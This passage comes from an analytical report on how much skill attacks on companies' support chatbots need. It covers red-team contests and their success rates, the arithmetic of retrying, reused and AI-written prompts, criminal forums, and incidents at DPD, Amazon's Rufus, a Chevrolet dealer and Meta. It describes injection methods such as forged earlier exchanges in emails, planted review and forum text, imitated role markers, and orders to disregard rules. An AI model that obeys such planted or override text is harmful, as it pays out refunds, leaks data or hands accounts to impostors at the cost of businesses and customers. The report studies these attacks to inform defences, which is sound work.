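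An attack that needs no special tools can still need skill. In *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag describes attacking a company's support chatbot with the company's permission, using only a browser. He obtained the system prompt, a description of the chatbot's tools and details of the servers behind it. The attack had five stages, each exploiting a different design fault, and few customers would know to look for these faults.

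Inti De Ceukelaire's work on support agents, which he presented in 2026 at the hacker convention DEF CON 34, is mostly at the fourth level. According to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), it earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He used no automated scanners. Many of the attacks relied on details of how email works. Some agents identified customers by a field that the sender could alter, so an attacker could pose as someone else. In another attack, an email contained an invented earlier exchange. The support software displayed it as an approval from the company, and the agent went ahead with a $4,200 refund.

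Much of this has little to do with persuading a model. If the software around the model identifies the wrong customer, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will still give one person's data to another. But one attack in the talk required no technical skill, only an account on a company's community forum. A comment there mentioned a promotional code that didn't exist. Software copied the comment into the assistant's document store, and the assistant cited it to customers who asked about discounts.

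The $50,000 came from the attacks that worked, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many companies withstood the attacks. The sum therefore shows that a skilled person can earn good money this way, but not how common the flaws are.

### Public contests

Professional testers are a poor guide to what the public can do. Public contests draw a wider range of people, and the early ones suggested that beginners could do well. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more than 2,000 people attacked eight leading chatbots over three days at DEF CON in August 2023. One student told a chatbot that his name was the credit card number it had on file, then asked for his name, and the chatbot gave him the number. KQED quoted him as saying that he had never used AI before and had just taken first place. The trick needed no training, but one leader's success is weak evidence of how well the other contestants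 did.

HackAPrompt, also from 2023, challenged people to make a model abandon its task and print a different phrase (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). The online game Tensor Trust and a password challenge from Immersive Labs, a training company, gave volunteers similar puzzles. All of these used models that providers have long since replaced.

Later contests were larger or better designed:

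| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf trial, 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | Mostly a user in the chat | 2.9% to 6.4% of players who reached the last level beat it |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 461,640 | Sender of an email to someone else's assistant | About 3,000 different prompts met the goal and evaded the defences |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | User, or writer of planted text | Over 62,000 successes |
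| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | Writer of planted text | 8,648 successes |

Gandalf is an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a model out of a password. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from late 2024 that randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings. One setting was a chatbot restricted to particular topics, much like a shop's AI assistant.

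The trial had six levels. The first had no defence, and the second added a short instruction about what was forbidden. The next three came in random order, each with a stronger defence, and the last combined those three. Players solved between 1.01 and 1.95 levels on average, depending on the model and the setting. Few reached the last level, which came only after beating the other five, and at most 6.4% of those who did solved it. Most people therefore got little further than the level without a defence. Some probably stopped out of boredom, but a fraudster with money at stake might have continued.

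In LLMail-Inject, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email. They could not see the assistant's replies, but the organisers explained how the defences worked and told them which steps of an attack had succeeded. About 29,000 of the roughly 208,000 different prompts made the assistant use its email tool as the attacker wanted, and about a tenth of those also escaped detection.

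*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that offered $171,800 in prizes for getting 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated products. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, a category that would include giving an undeserved refund, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. Planting a sentence in a review is no harder than arguing in a chat, so being able to write in places like reviews seems to have helped these contestants more than extra skill would help most people.

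Each session counted in these percentages apparently included several attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. Rates from different contests are comparable only if they count the same thing.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*) ran on the same platform with newer models. To succeed, most attacks had to do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked providers to switch off any additional filters, so a product with filters might be harder to attack.

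### Whether contestants resemble customers

Contestants are not a random sample of customers. They choose to take part because they like puzzles or want the prize money, and many know a lot about language models. Zou and colleagues call their contestants "expert red-teamers", meaning people who attack a system in order to test it. Nasr and colleagues offered a first prize of $8,000 in their contest.

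The people who attack a shop's assistant are self-selected, just as contest entrants are. Most customers will never try to manipulate the assistant, so their inability to do so doesn't affect the shop's security. Security depends on how well people do once they decide to try, which contests measure fairly directly, though they can't measure how many customers will try.

Activity in contests is also uneven. In the 2026 contest, the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if the same 50 people led on both counts, the others succeeded about as often per attempt, so the leaders would have been more persistent but not obviously more skilful. This comparison is rough because contestants could choose which scenarios to attack.

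The more serious difference is probably that contestants knew exactly what counted as success and risked nothing by failing. In the 2026 contest, they could also read the conversation that came before their planted text. A refund fraudster has to guess how the assistant works, and risks being caught after giving the shop a name and address. Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and say the rates don't show how often real attacks happen.

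Players of Gandalf, a game in which people try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, had no cash prize and needed no expertise to enter, so they may be closest to the general public. But keeping a password secret differs from applying a returns policy, which requires the assistant to use the customer's account of what happened to make a decision.

### Ordinary language and quick feedback

The argument that attacks need little skill depends on five claims: attackers can use ordinary language, they see immediately whether an attempt worked, trying again takes almost no effort, successful prompts spread, and AI can write new ones.

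The first claim is well supported. One successful email in LLMail-Inject was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who was in trouble with the boss and offered pizza and beer for help. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attempts that gave a plausible reason for the harmful action succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for those that imitated the formatting of a system message. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, reached only 4.3%, and purely emotional appeals reached 1.6%. Most attempts combined several strategies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one, but technical tricks don't seem to have given contestants a large advantage.

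Technical knowledge mattered more when the defences were better. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that direct instructions worked on Phi-3, a small open model, but GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, required messages that seemed to fit the task it was already doing. The highest-ranked teams often imitated the markers that separate one role's messages from another's, which few members of the public know about.

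An attacker using a chat window gets quick feedback. Someone who is refused a refund can see which rule the assistant mentions and adjust their story. An attack by email usually gets no answer, so LLMail-Inject's contestants depended on the organisers to tell them how far they had got. Zenity's replica was unusual because it replied to the attacker, so the researchers could learn from each email before writing the next.

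### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts, which one person could type in an evening, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

The table compares this with the highest rate in the same contest and with the 0.01% that OpenAI reported this year for direct injection against GPT-6 Astra.

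| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 23% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a person who sends the same request 200 times with small changes is mostly repeating one attempt. If the assistant refuses the first version for a reason that applies to all of them, the other 199 add very little to the chance of success. Chance plays some part because a model's output varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks to the same model again, many failed, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked a second time.

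An average rate also hides differences between tasks. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If attempts were spread evenly, the success rate was about 1.4% in those 13 scenarios and zero in the other 24. Two hundred attempts would then have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in a vulnerable scenario and no chance in the others. An attacker who faces one of the 37 at random would have about a 33% chance, roughly half of what the simple calculation gives. This estimate probably exaggerates the difference between scenarios, since more attempts might have broken some of the other 24.

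An attacker who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt, and the simple formula would then give too low a figure. In the 2026 contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for most models. For a few, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, they rose faster for a while, perhaps because contestants had found a good strategy and reused it.

The 200 attempts could also come from 200 customers who each try once. Their attempts would likely differ much more than one customer's retries, so the simple formula may be more accurate in this case. A limit on messages per customer would not prevent attempts spread across customers in this way.

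Such a limit does help against a persistent individual. If a shop allows ten refund requests a day, 200 attempts take 20 days. Ending the conversation after several suspicious messages can be more effective. Pfister and colleagues estimated from the Gandalf data that closing a session after the combined defence had flagged three messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every filter. In those cases, the players had already set off the filters while working towards a successful prompt. But honest customers with unusual questions would sometimes lose their sessions too.

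A limit on guesses also depends on recognising when the same person tries again. De Ceukelaire found a support agent that treated variants of one email address as different addresses, so an attacker could get extra guesses at a security code. Where the agent counted correctly, De Ceukelaire could sometimes start again by telephone, because the phone system kept a separate count.

A patch partway through an attack can lower the attacker's chances. Suppose the shop notices the failed attempts after the first 50 and changes something that cuts the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 63% to about 28%. But many small shops probably have nobody reading the logs, so they wouldn't notice the attempts. Larger companies can also be slow. Zenity reported its attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 24 April and paid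 an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised attacks like the ones it had reported, and Zenity warned that other wordings would still work.

### Copied prompts

If successful prompts spread, one skilled person can do the work for thousands of others. Zou and colleagues found a template that an attacker could reuse by replacing only the description of the harmful task. It worked for 58% of the tested tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. In the 2026 contest, a single contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

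Nasr and colleagues' contest awarded $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. Short prompts are easier to share, but the contest prompts were for specific test scenarios and would be of little use in a shop's chat.

Whether a copied prompt works depends heavily on which model it first broke. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. So a low-skill attacker who wants to break a strong model with a copied prompt needs one from somebody who has already broken a strong model. Such prompts are rare, and the people who write them have reason to sell them to the model's provider or keep them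 private. The researchers published only 95 attacks, all of them on Qwen, and none of these worked on any closed model.

Newer models also resist old prompts better, at least within some families. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks from the contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because some of the attacks had first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results were less encouraging when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed prompts from LLMail-Inject on models that had not been in that contest. The prompts succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 47% on GPT-5 mini.

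Copied prompts are therefore likely to work against a shop that uses a cheap or old model. A current leading model gives much more protection, as long as the shop's plugin doesn't assign the visitor's text a higher role than it should have.

### Attempts written by AI

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested whether AI could write new attacks. They had GPT-5.4 read successful prompts from the second phase of LLMail-Inject, ten at a time, and build a list of techniques. They then used the list to generate 500 new prompts, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2, the stronger model. The success rate against GPT-5.2 is low, but nobody had to write the prompts by hand.

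A low-skill attacker couldn't easily repeat this, because the researchers had a large collection of successful attacks to learn from and a program that checked the results. A commercial chatbot may also refuse to write an attack. Models with downloadable parameters are one way round this, because no provider checks the requests, and some criminals remove the models' safety behaviour altogether. Writing attacks also costs very little. Help Net Security's article on stolen keys mentions a reseller that charges around ten cents per million tokens, which is enough for a thousand attempts of a thousand tokens each.

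### Tools among criminals

Criminals could make low-skill attacks more common by selling what they know. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes a study of 163 discussions on 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025. Forum members shared prompts for getting past safety rules. Many of the "criminal AI" products on sale were ordinary commercial models with a new interface and a jailbreak prompt. Their buyers are the closest modern equivalent of script kiddies, since they pay for a prompt they could have copied. They aren't necessarily a threat to a shop's assistant, because getting a model to help write a phishing email is a different problem from getting the shop's assistant to give a refund.

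Interest in attacking AI products seems to be growing. Bitsight, a security company, studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to tools) rose by 67%. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. If such tools become easy to buy, people at the second level of skill could carry out attacks that now require the fourth or fifth.

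One product on the forums suggests how little skill an attacker might need. The buyer pastes in stolen keys to commercial AI models, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets, and an AI agent then searches the targets for weaknesses. The owners of the keys pay the bill. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 systems, which Bitsight could not verify. The tool looks for weaknesses in computer systems generally rather than trying to persuade chatbots, but its buyer needs little except money and a target.

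Forum posts are weak evidence of attacks. The 67% rise combines three topics, so it doesn't show how much of the growth concerned prompt injection. People may also mention a technique because they read about it in the news. On the same forums, mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Bitsight thinks police action and a move to closed channels explain part of that fall, so mentions can change for reasons unrelated to how much crime forum members commit. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who co-wrote the earlier study, suggests tracking the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as using AI, though he adds that advertising doesn't prove adoption.

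## What users with little skill have done to real products

Incidents at named companies show more reliably than forum posts what people without technical training have done to AI assistants. In the most serious well-documented case, strangers may have got into as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's support system. Most of the other cases did little more than embarrass a company, and two widely shared stories were probably false.

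### Embarrassment at DPD and free answers from Rufus

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp was trying to find a missing parcel using the British chatbot of the delivery company DPD. The chatbot couldn't help him or connect him to a person, so he began to play with it. He asked for a poem about a useless chatbot, and it wrote one that criticised DPD. It also swore at him after he told it to disregard any rules against swearing. He posted screenshots, which spread widely.

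The chatbot could only send messages, so DPD lost only some reputation and, for a while, part of its customer service. The case is well documented because DPD confirmed what Beauchamp had posted. The company said that an error had occurred after a system update and that it had switched off the AI component, but it didn't explain what the update had changed. If the update had removed the chatbot's instructions about tone, the poem broke no rule and the fault was a gap in the system prompt. The swearing looks more like direct prompt injection, since Beauchamp asked the chatbot to set its rules aside.

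Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. People on Reddit worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude and that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to block other uses. They claimed to have got past the filter by arguing with the assistant or telling it to stop refusing.

Amazon then had to pay for the answers. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI products, called this an expensive problem, but Fast Company's article gives no figure. Lasso's researchers reported the weakness under their own name, though they have a commercial interest in it, and the Reddit users' claims are anonymous.

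Researchers also got Rufus to list places to get dangerous chemicals and to suggest how minors could buy alcohol illegally. These answers are better described as jailbreaks, because Claude's provider wouldn't want the model to give them in any application. In the same exchange as the answer about chemicals, Rufus had refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, so Amazon's restrictions were hindering ordinary shoppers without stopping a much worse request.

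### Screenshots from McDonald's and Chipotle

In spring 2026, people on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that the McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code for anyone who asked, but the claim may be false. One person advised others to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. According to an automated news summary on X, the story drew 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent.

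A nearly identical story had spread in March about Pepper, the assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, told the trade publication CIO that someone had made the image in Photoshop. She added that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code.

Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's. Evans gave her name and made a technical claim that would be embarrassing if a customer proved it wrong. The McDonald's denial came from an anonymous source, who described an investigation that nobody outside the company has seen. Both companies have a reason to deny the stories, but the Chipotle story is very likely false, and the McDonald's story is unproven and probably false too.

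A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before capturing it, which takes less skill than most attacks on a chatbot. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out earlier messages in which the user told the assistant what to write. Wide sharing doesn't make the evidence stronger, because everyone is relying on the same image.

The McDonald's story was easy to believe because it resembled real cases, including Rufus, but the resemblance didn't show that it was true. Confirmation from the company, as in the DPD case, or a test by someone unconnected to the original post would be better evidence. A trace of the attack that outsiders can check, such as an email from the company's own system, also helps.

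### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a website visitor, told the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the customer said and to describe each reply as legally binding. He then asked for a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Fast Company puts the car's price at $76,000.

The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and could only write messages, not take payments or draw up sales contracts, so the dealer was embarrassed but lost no money. There is no good evidence that anyone completed a sale, but later reports have exaggerated the outcome. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report, says the attacker tricked the chatbot "into selling" the car.

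Bakke's screenshots are the main evidence for the conversation. Other visitors posted odd results, including Python code, from the same chatbot at about the same time, so Bakke probably didn't invent the conversation. The case is direct prompt injection because he gave the chatbot a new rule that no car dealer would want, which required no technical knowledge.

### When a chatbot's words bind the company

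To decide whether Bakke could have demanded his car, a court would generally ask how a reasonable person in his position would have understood the company's words. A company can't escape a promise merely because it came from software. Online shops, for example, make valid sales without an employee approving each one.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, involved no attack. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused to pay the difference.

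Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

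The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false information without reasonable care, so that they rely on it and lose money. It therefore didn't need to find that the chatbot had made a contract, and the result didn't depend on the technology. The chatbot was probably of an older and simpler kind, since the conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal ruled in early 2024, which Fast Company mistakenly gives as the date of the chatbot's error.

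The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. But its reasoning could also apply to a shop whose assistant gets the returns policy wrong. If the kitchenware shop's assistant tells an honest customer that she has 40 days to return a kettle instead of 30, and she waits until day 35 because of it, her position is much like Moffatt's.

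Bakke's position was very different, because he knew the dealer didn't want to sell him a car for a dollar. In English law, the usual example is *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), in which a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when he meant a price per skin. The court didn't let the buyer enforce the bargain, because he must have realised the mistake. American law is similar. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, lets someone escape a contract made by mistake, under certain conditions, if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, and both were true of Bakke.

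A car dealer in California may be able to cancel a contract even when the buyer acted in good faith. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper had printed a dealer's price for a used Jaguar as $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a buyer who didn't know about the error tried to pay the advertised price. The California Supreme Court found that there was a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because the mistake was honest and enforcing the price would have been grossly unfair. The difference in that case was $12,000, so a court would be very unlikely to enforce a sale at one dollar.

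| What the assistant promises | What the customer knows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A car for a dollar | That the dealer cannot mean it | No enforceable sale |
| Returns within 40 days, after an ordinary question | Nothing to suggest an error | The shop may well have to honour it or pay compensation |
| Returns within 40 days, after the customer tells the assistant to say so | That the promise is not the shop's | The customer has a very weak claim |
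| Returns within a year, because of a false statement planted in a review | Nothing to suggest an error | The shop may well bear the loss, as Air Canada did |

The last row is an inference from the Moffatt decision, since no court appears to have ruled on planted text. The inference seems reasonable because the shopper did nothing wrong and the shop chose to let its assistant read the review. A company may therefore have a good defence if the attacker brings a claim, but a poor one if the claim comes from someone the attack misled.

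The law also helps a company only if it can prove what happened. A customer could show a court the assistant's promise and leave out the instruction that produced it. The company would then need its own record of the conversation, but some chatbot plugins don't show the owner messages that a visitor has forged. The company's position is even weaker if the assistant has already acted. The Chevrolet dealer could refuse to hand over the car, but a shop whose assistant has paid out a refund would have to recover the money.

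### Account takeovers through Meta's support system

In March 2026, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. Its product page promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta had a real problem to solve, because people locked out of their accounts often couldn't reach a human. It also promoted the assistant as a protection against account theft.

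Attackers used Meta's assistant to steal accounts. They pretended to be a locked-out owner and asked the assistant to link the account to an email address they controlled. They used a VPN, a common commercial service that hides a person's location, to appear to be near the real owner. Some reports say the attackers also used AI to animate or alter the victim's photos when Meta asked for a selfie. After resetting the password, they could lock the owner out.

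By 31 May 2026, instructions for the method were spreading across several Telegram channels, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Anyone who could follow a short video could try it, so it required very little skill. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts the method with older ways of stealing an account, such as phishing the owner or bribing a phone company's staff to take over the owner's number.

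Many attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that two of the stolen names were together worth more than a million dollars. Others wanted an audience. Pro-Iranian messages appeared on the Obama White House's old Instagram account and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that they had used the chatbot to do it.

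Ordinary users could lose their privacy as well as their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, lists direct messages, photos, dates of birth and contact details among the information an intruder could have reached. Meta didn't know what, if anything, intruders had looked at.

This is by far the best documented of the cases. Meta described the fault in writing to state authorities, which is a more serious matter than a reply to a journalist. There is also outside evidence for the method that a faked screenshot couldn't have produced. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that the attacker's mailbox in one video was publicly readable, and that the news site TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox had received the email with the verification code.

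### Dates and numbers in the state filings

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Nebraska had 37. If the dates are right, the method worked for more than six weeks before Meta noticed.

The 17 April start date for the attacks is uncertain. It comes only from the web form, and SAN points out that Meta's letter doesn't say when the attacks began. The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, traces the first mention of the flaw on Telegram to late March, soon after the assistant's launch. People may have discussed the flaw for a few weeks before anyone exploited it, or Meta may not have found the earliest attacks.

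The end date is also disputed. According to The Decoder, Meta made an emergency repair on the evening of 29 May, two days before the company says it discovered the problem. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. Users were still reporting stolen accounts on 2 June, though some may have noticed the loss late. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim made on Telegram that Meta had only removed a button and left the system behind it open. That claim deserves some suspicion because it came from people who were selling stolen usernames or discussing how to steal them.

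The total of 20,225 is an upper limit because, according to Meta, some of the accounts "may have been accessed legitimately by account owners". Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who didn't use two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered.

People often need account recovery because they no longer have their old email address. An honest owner who gave a new address would have triggered the same fault as a thief and received the same link. Meta's records would show a reset through an unfamiliar address in both cases, so the company would have to guess from other signs whether the owner or a thief had requested it.

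News reports often omitted this qualification. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) states that attackers hijacked all 20,225 accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) gives the figure first as "at least 20,225" and later as an upper limit. SecurityWeek correctly explained that the true number could be smaller.

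The true number could also be larger if Meta was wrong to assume that the attackers couldn't get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which its count leaves out.

### Conflicting accounts of two-factor authentication

Early reports claimed that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* called this inexplicable, and The Decoder wrote that the attackers had bypassed the protection entirely.

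According to Meta's letter, though, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers who released the video on Telegram also said the method failed on every account with two-factor authentication. They were boasting about the method, so they had little reason to understate its reach. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted such accounts with password resets but hadn't taken them over.

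Some users still disagree. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* (2026) notes that several told the news site BleepingComputer they had lost accounts with two-factor authentication turned on. Jane Manchun Wong reported the same about one of her secondary accounts, and she is a more credible witness than most because she is a security researcher who used to work at Meta.

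Both sides could be mostly right. If an attacker resets the password on an account with two-factor authentication, the owner's old password stops working, so the owner is locked out even though the attacker can't log in either. The owner could easily mistake this for theft. That wouldn't explain a case in which a stranger actually used such an account. The Decoder mentions a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, that was reportedly still working when the article was published, and some of the victims may have lost their accounts that way. Two-factor authentication probably stopped this attack in most cases, but Meta hasn't publicly explained the exceptions.

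### Whether the Meta case was prompt injection

Prompt injection requires a model to depart from what its developer intended, and Meta denies that this happened. Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and it blamed a bug in a separate code path that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, the attackers exploited an ordinary software bug behind the chatbot.

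Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, also doubted that the case was prompt injection, four days before Meta's letter. He wrote that it "hardly even qualifies" and blamed Meta for giving a support bot the power to complete a takeover in one step. Khaleej Times reported that experts who spoke to Reuters did call it prompt injection. The Decoder did too, and cited The CyberSec Guru's description of it as a textbook confused deputy. SecurityWeek also described a confused deputy, but blamed a logic flaw in the assistant.

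The label matters because each reading suggests a different repair.

| Reading | What failed | Remedy it suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software bug | The check on the email address | Repair that check and look for others like it | The assistant keeps its powers, so the next missing check is just as dangerous |
| Prompt injection | The model's judgement of the request | Train the model or filter what users write | An attacker can send the same words as an honest owner |
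| Confused deputy | The assistant used its authority for someone who had none | Have the account system check the person's rights itself | Owners who have lost their old email address need another way to prove who they are |
| Too much power in one step | Meta's decision to let the assistant do this at all | Take the power away or add a further step | Locked-out owners wait longer for help |

Treating this attack as prompt injection leads to the least useful fix, because the attackers' request contained no trick for a filter to detect. A locked-out account owner might have typed the same sentence, and no model can identify the sender from that sentence alone. A better-trained model could ask more questions, but an impostor could answer some of them from the victim's public profile.

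If the assistant were replaced by a web form that asked for a username and an email address, and the software behind the form failed to check the address, the same people could steal the same accounts without a language model. This comparison makes Meta's explanation quite convincing. The attackers' claim to own an account also resembles the false story about a cracked kettle lid, which is fraud rather than injection.

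Meta's reading is open to doubt because the company hasn't published the assistant's instructions. If Meta instructed the model to confirm a person's identity before linking a new address, and the attackers got it to skip that step, the model departed from its developer's intentions and the attack counts as prompt injection. The videos are consistent with this. They show the assistant adding a new address to the account and sending a code there, whereas Meta's letter describes a reset link going to an address that the system failed to check. Meta doesn't explain how the two relate. It also has an interest in describing its flagship AI product as working properly.

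The published evidence better fits an ordinary authorisation failure, but Meta's letter somewhat understates the flaw in the design. Before the launch, somebody had decided that a conversation could lead to a new password without the system contacting the owner at an address or device already on record. The Decoder identifies that contact as the missing safeguard. Meta has promised to repair the email check before it relaunches the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms, which goes beyond fixing a single bug. The repair would work equally well whichever label is right, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the conversation.

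### What published incidents cannot show

None of these cases includes a count of failed attempts. Meta's figure covers accounts that attackers probably entered, but the company hasn't published how many times people tried. The method would have worked about four times in five if there were 25,000 attempts, but only about once in a hundred if there were two million. The public record is consistent with both rates, which would lead to very different conclusions about the assistant.

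The problem is worse with viral posts. A person who tries and fails to get a poem out of a chatbot has nothing to post, so the public sees only the successes. The DPD and Chevrolet cases show that two chatbots could fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do. They also can't be used to judge which protections work, because an attack that a company blocks rarely becomes a story.

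Viral cases are also unrepresentative because people share what is funny. They are more likely to share a parcel company's chatbot swearing than a customer getting £38 back for an undamaged kettle. Small frauds could therefore be much more common than reported, or they could be rare.

Companies tend to disclose only what they have to. Before the filings, Meta declined to tell journalists how many users the incident had affected. The 20,225 figure became public because American states require companies to report certain breaches of personal data. Companies usually don't have to report undeserved refunds, the cost of writing free Python programs for users, or bad advice from an assistant, which is probably one reason nobody knows what Rufus cost Amazon.

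Even Meta's letter, a filing, omits most of what an engineer would want to know. In it, Meta doesn't name the model, describe its instructions or explain why the attacks went unnoticed for six weeks. Meta also hasn't published any conversation in which the assistant refused an attacker, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever did.

Second-hand reports add errors and are slow to include corrections. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish article that mentions events from September 2026, still describes the number of stolen accounts as unclear, three months after Meta reported an upper limit for that number. It also reports that the same support function will soon be available in more countries.

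## Limiting the damage outside the model

Meta's promised repair to its email check doesn't depend on how persuasive the person in the chat is, whereas a better-trained model or a filter would only make persuasion less likely to succeed. Both kinds of control are useful, but a shop that confuses them will overestimate how safe its money and its customers' records are.

Some controls limit the harm even if an attacker can make the model output anything, including any tool call, while others only lower the chance of that happening. David C suggests planning for this worst case, in which a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

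### Which measures still hold

| Measure | Effect after an attacker has persuaded the model | Does it bind an expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording in the system prompt | None | No |
| Filter on incoming text | None | No, though it costs the expert time |
| Limit on messages per customer | None | Only until the expert opens more accounts |
| Limit on the total paid out per day | Caps the loss | Yes |
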